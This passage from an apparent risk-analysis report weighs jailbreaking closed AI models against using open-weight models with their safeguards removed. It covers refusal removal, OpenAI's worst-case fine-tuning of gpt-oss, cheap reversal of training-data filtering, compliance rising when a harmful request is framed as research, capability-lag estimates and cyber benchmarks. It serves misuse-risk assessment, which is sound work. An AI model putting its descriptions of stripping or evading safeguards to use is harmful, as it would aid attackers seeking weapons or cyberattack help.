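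Stamos was judging what the jailbreak had produced, while Sacks was considering what it might unlock. Sacks had a point, because the output testers get from a jailbreak is only a minimum for Vc, and someone else might get more with the same technique. Anthropic answered that the technique had not exposed any of the cyber abilities unique to Mythos. If Anthropic's tests were thorough, that is a better reason for calm than the modest flaws in Amazon's report.

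The choice of comparison model also matters. In its first statement on the affair, Anthropic named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a model with similar abilities. GPT-5.5 is closed, so an attacker can fall back on it only if it gives the help without a jailbreak, and OpenAI could tighten its safeguards later. Anthropic's later result with the open-weight Kimi K2.7 is better evidence of what an attacker could use instead.

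Comparisons like these are still uncommon. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations fail to measure models systematically against existing tools and models. A year earlier, Nikolić and colleagues had noted that it is often unclear whether someone could get a jailbroken model's help by other means, such as an internet search. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with an unrestricted o3, which gives an estimate of both Vo and Vc, but they didn't measure how likely anyone was to jailbreak the real o3, with or without a surrogate.

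One study could cover both halves. Researchers could run an open model without safeguards on tasks with checkable answers, then measure how often jailbreaks of the closed model succeed on the tasks the open model fails. Suppose the closed model can do all of 100 tasks and the open model can do 90. Jailbreaks produce a correct result on 5% of the tasks without a surrogate and 20% with one. The surrogate adds 15 successes, but if successes are spread evenly, only 1.5 of those are on tasks the open model can't do. If the open model could do none of the tasks, all 15 would count, though the reported success rate would still be 20%.

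Across the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, jailbreaks cut accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. If open models also tend to fail on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, a jailbroken closed model may give its worst help on the tasks an attacker needs it for.

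## What an open model can do once its safeguards are removed

To find out which tasks an open model fails, researchers have to test it as an attacker would use it, with its safeguards removed. Its developer may not have tested it that way. Suppose a released model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous questions and answers the other two correctly, so it scores 2%. If a copy without safeguards answers all 100 and gets 80 right, it scores 80%, and jailbreaking a closed model is worth the trouble only if that model scores higher. The 80% is the model's effective capability, meaning what it can do for a misuser who has removed its safeguards.

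Removing a model's safeguards makes it refuse less often and may make its answers worse, but can't supply facts the model never learned. Researchers therefore need to separately assess the model's refusal rate, the quality of its answers and the facts it has learned.

### Refusals hide what larger models know

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested ten open-weight models before and after removing their safeguards. Five were Llama-3 models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five were Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

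The researchers measured willingness by how often each model complied with 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They measured knowledge by each model's accuracy on nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related topics, then multiplied the two rates to estimate effective capability. Grading the answers to the harmful questions would have been a more direct test, but the researchers knew of no suitable set of expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous.

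The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests with safeguards in place, and with up to 95% once the safeguards were removed. Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' knowledge. With or without them, accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. The table shows what these figures imply if the smallest and largest models both comply with 5% of requests before the safeguards are removed and 95% after.

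| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on biology questions | 55% | 85% |
| Estimated capability with safeguards | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Estimated capability without safeguards | 52.3% | 80.8% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 49.5 | 76.5 |

The difference between the released and stripped versions grows with model size because the larger model has more knowledge, while refusals keep both released models' scores near zero. Someone who tested only the released versions could conclude that the larger model was hardly more dangerous. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception because it complied much more often than its relatives even with its safeguards in place.

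These estimates probably overstate what the small models know. Guessing gets 25% of four-choice questions right, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on this biology test. An accuracy of 55% may therefore reflect little real knowledge, whereas 85% is much harder to explain by such shortcuts. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model that answers harmless questions correctly may do worse on dangerous ones, so the estimates could also be too high for every model.

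They also found that some ways of removing safeguards damage a model more than others. One method lowered the rated quality of answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another left quality almost unchanged, so an attacker can choose the copy that works better. The first method's damage had not appeared in the multiple-choice scores.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) comes closest to a replication on 2026 models. It covers 42 models whose refusals had been removed, a process informally called abliteration, and reports changes in average capability of between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. Even the largest loss would matter mainly for tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

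That study compared newer models with their predecessors, so it doesn't settle whether the gap still widens with size. It included models of around 32 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading open models. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that someone has removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, but that nobody has publicly established whether the same can be done to the newest models of that size.

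### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Removing a model's safeguards gives an attacker access to what the model can already do. A well-funded attacker could also train it to do the harmful task better. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how much this training would add. Developers had usually reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which revealed little about what someone could do after altering them.

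The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first produced a version of the larger gpt-oss model that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained copies for biology and hacking that could also use a web browser.

The researchers compared these copies with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used the unrestricted version of OpenAI's closed model o3 only in biology, because the ordinary version refused hacking tests just 0.7% of the time.

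A released model's score on biology tests can be misleading. On one test of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

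The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3 on practical knowledge, but the two are nearly equal by either figure. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

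Ending refusals and using the browser accounted for most of the improvement in biology but helped little with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking test, and web pages rarely helped it solve a problem. Extra training slightly raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the change was within the margin of error and left it below o3. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless the testers gave it hints.

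Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-funded attacker might manage that many while searching published code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. These results are for models from August 2025. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete an attack on a simulated company network.

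Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, and the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. This helped persuade the company to release gpt-oss.

But o3 was not the strongest closed system available. OpenAI was already treating a newer one, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. An attacker who could jailbreak it might have gained more than the comparison with o3 suggests.

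OpenAI was also judging its own release. It chose the tests, the comparison models and the threshold, and a reassuring result supported publishing the model. SecureBio's involvement lessens this concern, as does the fact that outsiders can now alter gpt-oss and test it themselves. But they can't repeat the whole comparison because OpenAI doesn't publish an unrestricted o3.

The researchers' result is a serious attempt at a worst case, but they list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was limited, and they used fairly simple tools. Further training on the biology material that OpenAI had left out might also have helped. On the other hand, they used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few attackers could match.

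### What tests of an unmodified model leave out

Most evaluations of open models don't go even this far. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capabilities and safeguards, but the agency did not test a version with refusals removed. It warned that its safeguard results were only a lower bound on misuse, because they measured how easily someone could misuse the model through prompting alone. Tse and colleagues make the same point about ordinary tests, and say that developers should have to test the worst case before publishing weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for assessing open models after malicious modification.

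The released model's score is a lower bound on its effective capability, and the gap between them depends largely on how often the model refuses. On the biological threat questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero, but its effective capability was above the expert baseline. On the hacking tests, where it never refused, its score and effective capability were almost the same.

Jailbreaking an open model doesn't reliably show what it can do without safeguards, because the jailbreak may make its answers worse. CAISI found that public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's responses less detailed. Wallace and colleagues relied partly on jailbreaks to get the rival open models to answer the biological threat questions, so those models may have been more capable than their scores showed.

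Some open models need no modification because they already do what the attacker wants. GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Kimi K3 also attempted exploit development despite its safeguards, according to *Guardrails Under Test*.

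These results are consistent with each other if the models were responding mainly to the stated purpose. Criminals and security testers do much of the same work to build an exploit, so a request that doesn't state a motive may look legitimate. *Guardrails Under Test* tested 27 models, most of them open, on terrorism requests. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated reason changed from causing harm to doing research, even though the technical request stayed the same.

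An attacker gains little by removing an open model's safeguards if the released version already does the task without refusing. Whether that model can replace a closed one then depends almost entirely on how well it does the task.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that removing a model's safeguards exposes little dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn from huge amounts of text, which makes it the natural stage to filter.

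O'Brien and colleagues tested this in August 2025 by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For others, they removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats, in some cases using a second AI system to check which documents were relevant. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

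The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. Their other abilities showed no clear loss. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, but the models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier methods, which tried to suppress knowledge after a model had learned it, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

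Tamper resistance is the amount of effort it takes to undo a safeguard by altering the model. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much, because anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expected finding the right training material to be harder. The collection they used, along with related tests, had cost its creators more than $200,000 to build, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

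Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination they tried withstood both further training and supplied documents. Supplying documents may not help a novice much, because the novice has to know which ones to look for. If a search tool can find them easily, the novice could also have found them without the model, though a capable model could still help the novice understand them.

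### How durable is filtering?

Later studies have found ways to strengthen filtering, but also reasons to doubt how long it lasts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. It used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, producing a model comparable to an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power.

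The 7,000-fold figure compares models trained from scratch. An attacker starts from a finished model that already understands language and related science, so the figure doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing power. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text, the model whose training data had words and phrases removed needed 13 times as much text to catch up as a model whose knowledge they had suppressed after training. The model whose training data had whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much.

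Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found filtering easier to reverse. Protein language models learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models do in text. The researchers trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse on viral proteins and barely affected their performance on others, although most of the loss came from one family of viruses. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model.

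They also estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data and the skill to use it could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing. The main barrier would then be the data and expertise, as O'Brien and colleagues had suspected.

Model size might change this, but the evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more capability from larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues. Larger protein models also needed more retraining relative to their original training, but larger medical models needed less. All of these models are far smaller than Kimi K3, so neither trend can safely be extended to it.

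A stronger challenge comes from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), which retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and argues that much of their apparent resistance came from how their weights were represented. After an adjustment that took little compute and left its answers unchanged, the filtered model learned about as fast as the unfiltered one. After 293 training steps, it answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the adjustment.

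The researchers conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance, but their results are less decisive. On questions that weren't part of the training, the adjusted filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. With only three runs of each, the difference could be noise, but it could also mean the filtered model still lacked some knowledge. The experiment does show that a safeguard can look strong against one kind of attack and much weaker against another.

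Developers may be able to strengthen filtering by also suppressing knowledge during pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did both with medical knowledge. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training text to match an unfiltered model as a model protected by filtering alone. The improvement is large, but they tested a small model on a harmless subject, and the retest by Rosati and colleagues is a reason to test the method against other attacks. Another technique, which makes models that analyse genetic material harder to retrain, has already partly failed against informed attackers, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

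OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering may not achieve much. The company filtered out some hazardous biology text and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities whose biology data had not been cut this way. Halving the data leaves plenty to learn from, so the result is only weak evidence of what complete removal would do.

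### A filtered model makes a weaker substitute

If filtering works, it makes an open model less useful to attackers, which gives them more reason to jailbreak a closed model that still has the knowledge. In the earlier example, if filtering cut the value of the open model's help from 95 to 40 but left the model just as good for practising jailbreaks, the surrogate's gain before cost would rise from 0.75 to 9.

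The attacker is still much worse off. Their expected total falls from about 95 to about 50, because they have lost a dependable source of help and now have more reason to try a less certain one. Successful filtering of open models would therefore make the closed model's safeguards more important.

All of this assumes that the attacker can't find an equally capable open model trained on unfiltered data, and that nobody has restored the filtered model's missing knowledge and shared the result. A novice may be unable to retrain a filtered model, but one skilled team could do it for everyone, just as one team can strip a model's refusals.

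Filtering probably also works better in some hazard domains than in others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. Parts of biology fit that description fairly well, but building an exploit depends much more on general programming skill and persistence over a long task. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was usually because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily or stopped too early, rather than because it lacked some fact about security. Filtering out enough to prevent a model from building exploits would probably also make it bad at programming.

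## How far behind open models are, and how the lag is measured

An open model with no safeguards left can still be a poor substitute for a closed model that is far enough ahead. Published estimates of the lag in general capability range from three to ten months. Much of that range comes from differences in method, and not every method measures what matters to an attacker.

### Months and points

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching the same level. To measure it, a researcher takes the best open model's score today and finds when a closed model first scored as high. The score difference between the best open and best closed models on a single date is measured in points rather than months.

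The two can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, closed models gain 2 points a month until January and 4 points a month after that.

| | 1 January | 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed score | 124 | 148 |
| Best open score | 112 | 132 |
| Score difference | 12 points | 16 points |
| Date closed models reached the open score | 1 July of the previous year | 1 March |
| Lag | 6 months | 4 months |

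Open models improved quickly, and their lag behind closed models shrank by two months. But the gap in scores grew by four points. Closed models were now improving twice as fast as before, so each month of lag covered twice as many points.

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. An estimate that uses only release days will therefore be lower than one that averages over every day.

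### Estimates for general capability

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of about 3 months since January 2023, or 7 points on the index. The uncertainty was large, with 90% confidence intervals of 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points. For a while in 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored as high as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

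In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag for the year so far at 4 months, or 8 points. This is weak evidence that open models were losing ground, because 4 months is well within the range of the earlier estimate, and the new figure covered only five months, compared with nearly three years for the earlier one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap was down to 5 points by 1 September.

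Another analysis from 2026 measured the lag on each of 17 benchmarks separately instead of combining them. For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first reaching a threshold and an open model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions.

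Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 are the most recent. They use an index designed for comparing models over time, made by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model at 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Ergo was only 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its lag was nearly twice as long because closed models had taken 12 weeks to get from Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

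In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line through results from a related Artificial Analysis index, which put the lag at zero on that day, 3 December. Dborin didn't trust the forecast, with good reason. The lag averaged over 18 separate benchmarks had shown almost no trend and stayed just under 5 months.

### Why the estimates disagree

A model can look more capable than it is if its training data includes questions from a public benchmark, or if its developers tune it to do well on that type of question. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues that public benchmarks are easier to game in this way and make open models look better than they are. Lambert, who works on open models himself, judged in February 2026 that the true gap was holding steady at about 6 months, and expected it to stay between 6 and 9 months. Epoch AI also cites evidence that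 open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

Contamination of this kind is probably the main reason the lag in the 17-benchmark analysis was so much longer on private questions, but there may be others. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so open models may have been weaker at reasoning. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty installation there can lower a model's score.

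The estimated lag depends on how catching up is defined. Because index scores contain error, Epoch AI treats an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is statistically significantly better. In practice, the open model has to score higher in at least 5% of recalculations on resampled data. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, its May 2026 estimate would have been 6 months instead of 4.

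For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Under the strict rule, it had caught up only with GPT-5. Under the looser rule, it could also count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because the uncertainty range around its score ran from 148.4 to 159.3.

Epoch AI compares the 8-point difference to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The same 8 points also correspond to a lag of only four months, partly because of the loose rule. Another reason is that closed models improve in jumps, and when an open model reaches GPT-5's level, its lag is counted only from the day a better closed model replaced GPT-5 as the best. An open model that is "four months behind" therefore matches the best closed model available four months ago, which may already have been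 several months old by then.

The measured lag also depends on which models researchers count. In October 2025, Epoch AI did not yet have enough results to score gpt-oss-120b and some other recent open models, so it warned that the gap at that time probably looked larger than it was. Counting only American open models on 3 December 2026 would give a lag of six months instead of three, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to American models.

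Any general figure for the lag is an average over very different tasks. In Mozilla's report, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, almost level with Sol, a leading closed model, which scored 88.8. But on a test of finding several facts in a very long text, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and Barry found a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber tasks.

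Averages over time have a similar problem. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that tracking the gap over the years with a single set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark is a product of its era. For example, an old test that open and closed models both nearly ace can no longer reveal a gap between them.

### What a month of lag is worth

The significance of a four-month lag depends on how much closed models improve in that time. One measure of improvement is the 50% time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which a model should succeed half the time. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving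 rapidly*, this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks.

If closed models double their horizon every *D* months and an open model is *L* months behind, the closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

**2^(L ÷ D)**

A lag of 4 months gives a factor of 2^(4 ÷ 3.6), or about 2.2. If the open model succeeds at ten-hour tasks half the time, the closed model succeeds at 22-hour tasks half the time. A lag of 6.5 months gives a factor of about 3.5.

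A lag of the same number of months used to mean a smaller capability gap, because the doubling time was longer. METR (2026) puts it at about 7 months for 2019 to 2025. Mozilla used an intermediate doubling time of 5.5 months and a lag of 4.4 months to calculate a 1.74-fold gap.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
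| 6.5 months | 1.9 times | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 3.1 times | 5.7 times |

A constant lag therefore means a growing gap in ability when progress speeds up. The lag can also shrink while the gap stays the same. Suppose open models could always do tasks half as long as those closed models could do. They would have been 7 months behind at the old rate of progress and only 3.6 months behind at the new one. People would report that open models had closed half the distance, even though their relative ability hadn't changed.

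Mozilla also estimated that the horizon of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if the horizon of closed models is now doubling every 3.6 months, open models growing at Mozilla's rate would slowly fall further behind. These figures come from different analyses, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how sensitive the forecast is to the estimated doubling times.

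Two reanalyses of METR's data help show how reliable the conversion is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 models that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But most of the irregularity is between 2 and 30 minutes, and the leading models are now well past that range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The conversion uses only the doubling time, and a 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would put the factor for a 4-month lag between 2.0 and 2.4.

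The bigger doubt is whether results on software tasks apply to other kinds of work. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability has clearly accelerated since 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. The conversion is probably a fair guide for writing exploits, which are easy to check, but a much poorer one for laboratory biology.

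### Which way the errors run

Some errors make the gap look smaller than it is. The most important is comparing only public models, since closed developers don't always release their best ones. Another is scoring a closed model with its safeguards on. Mozilla notes that the index scores for Fable 5 and Sol are for the deployed systems, including fallbacks, which send some requests to a different model. An attacker who got past the filters could get better help than the deployed system gives.

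Other errors make the gap look larger. Getting the best out of a model, which researchers call elicitation, takes work on its instructions, tools and settings. A closed model's developer does much of this work itself, while a tester may run an open model with a generic setup or on a badly configured server. An attacker with more time may get better results from the open model than the tester did. The private benchmarks can also favour closed models. OpenAI, for example, has had access to questions from one of the mathematics benchmarks. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score.

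Testing a closed model with its safeguards off, as UK AISI and CAISI did in their comparison with Kimi K3, is harder to classify. Such a test measures how much the model would help an attacker who had a perfect jailbreak, which is more help than most attackers would get.

Nobody has measured these errors well enough to add them up. For misuse, there is some reason to lean towards the longer estimates, because an attacker's target is usually more like a private benchmark than a public one. The target company's network is unlikely to have been in the model's training data. But the estimate of 8 to 10 months predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so it may already be too long.

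### Three frontiers

An open model's lag depends on whether it is compared with the best closed model that a developer has, the best that vetted users can reach, or the best open to the public. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to vetted users in February and releases it to everyone in April, and an open model matches it in July. The lag is six months measured from the model's completion, five from its release to vetted users and three from its public release.

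Outsiders know least about the models companies have in-house. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, holding a model back for two months puts it as far ahead of the public one as holding it back for four months would have before.

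The distinction between vetted and public users matters most in fields where developers restrict access. AISI said two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Access to Mythos Preview was restricted at the time, so measuring open models' lag against it reflects an advantage that few attackers could have used.

The public frontier is usually the relevant one for someone deciding whether to attempt a jailbreak. The vetted frontier matters only if the attacker has stolen credentials, or if a public model shares its weights with a restricted one, as Fable 5 does with Mythos 5. No jailbreak can reach a company's unreleased models, but they give an idea of what the public, and later the users of open models, will have next.

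The public frontier can also move backwards, as it did when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026. Raschka dates Fable 5's level from its first release on 9 June, so the figures don't reflect the shutdown.

An attacker who wants a copy of an open model without safeguards has to wait until its weights are published. Z.AI offered GLM-5.3 through an API before publishing the weights, so using the API launch date to measure the lag would understate the attacker's wait. Raschka avoids this by using the date the weights came out.

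Even then, not everyone can run the best open model. Mozilla reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of an Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware took up to a year to match the leading models. An attacker with one gaming computer may therefore be much further behind than the three months Raschka measured, unless they rent a larger machine or pay for access to a stripped model.

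## The gap in cyberattack capability

How far open models trail closed models in hacking depends mostly on the kind of attack. During 2026 they came within about four months of closed models on short technical tasks. They were further behind at breaking into whole networks, and no open model has yet got through a well-protected network in a published test. Evaluators test these abilities separately, and every test leaves out part of a real attack.

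### Skills, exploits and whole networks

The shortest tests cover single skills. AISI has a set of 96 small tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It grades them by the experience a person would need, from a data analyst who knows little about security to a specialist with ten years in the field. CAISI's similar test, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles in which the solver exploits a flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. All these tasks give the solver a target that has a weakness, whereas a real attacker has to find such a target first.

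Other tests give the model a flaw and measure whether it can build an exploit for it. ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon University benchmark behind the Chrome results above, provides a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model earns credit for 16 kinds of progress, from crashing the program to full control, which means running any code the attacker likes.

ExploitBench also doesn't require the model to find the flaw. An attacker needs to be able to both find flaws and build exploits for them, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out, but most cyber benchmarks measure exploit-building. These benchmarks are better evidence about attacks on people who haven't installed a published fix than about attacks through previously unknown flaws.

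The longest tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones", the company network from the earlier Kimi K3 example, has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether the model could break in. The designers also built in a route to full control and left out defenders.

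Those omissions probably make every model look more capable than it is. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, as Woodward and Rogoyski report in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). On a network with an alert security team, a noisy attacker may not get past the first few steps.

### GLM-5.2 and the jump it missed

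In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models on these tests. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 skill tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. This held at every level of difficulty, though only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

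The lag was longer on The Last Ones. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for cyber work. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill at that point or had trouble carrying out a long plan. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the skill tasks because it has fewer ranges.

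Together, these results put open models 4 to 7 months behind closed models. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But GLM-5.2 came out two months after the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it matched models released before those jumps. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump.

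CAISI reached a similar estimate in its own assessment of GLM-5.2, also in July. It judged the model's overall cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6, which came out in February. CAISI's scores for newer closed models show how much cyber ability improved over those four months.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | Not reported | 32% (estimated) |
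| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview (closed, vetted users only) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Few attackers could get access to Mythos Preview, so GPT-5.5, which scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2, was a more realistic target for a jailbreak. On the puzzles, jailbreaking GPT-5.5 would have gained an attacker 31 percentage points over GLM-5.2, but jailbreaking Opus 4.8 would have gained only 9. These are upper limits, because CAISI had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards.

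### Kimi K3 gets halfway

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2 came out. In a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's report earlier that month, so a difference of two or three points between assessments means little, but K3's eight-point lead is probably a real improvement.

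Kimi K3 still didn't finish an exploit for any of the 41 flaws. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing 41 times in a row, so Kimi K3 might have succeeded occasionally in a larger test. But its success rate was clearly far below the closed models' rate of about one in two.

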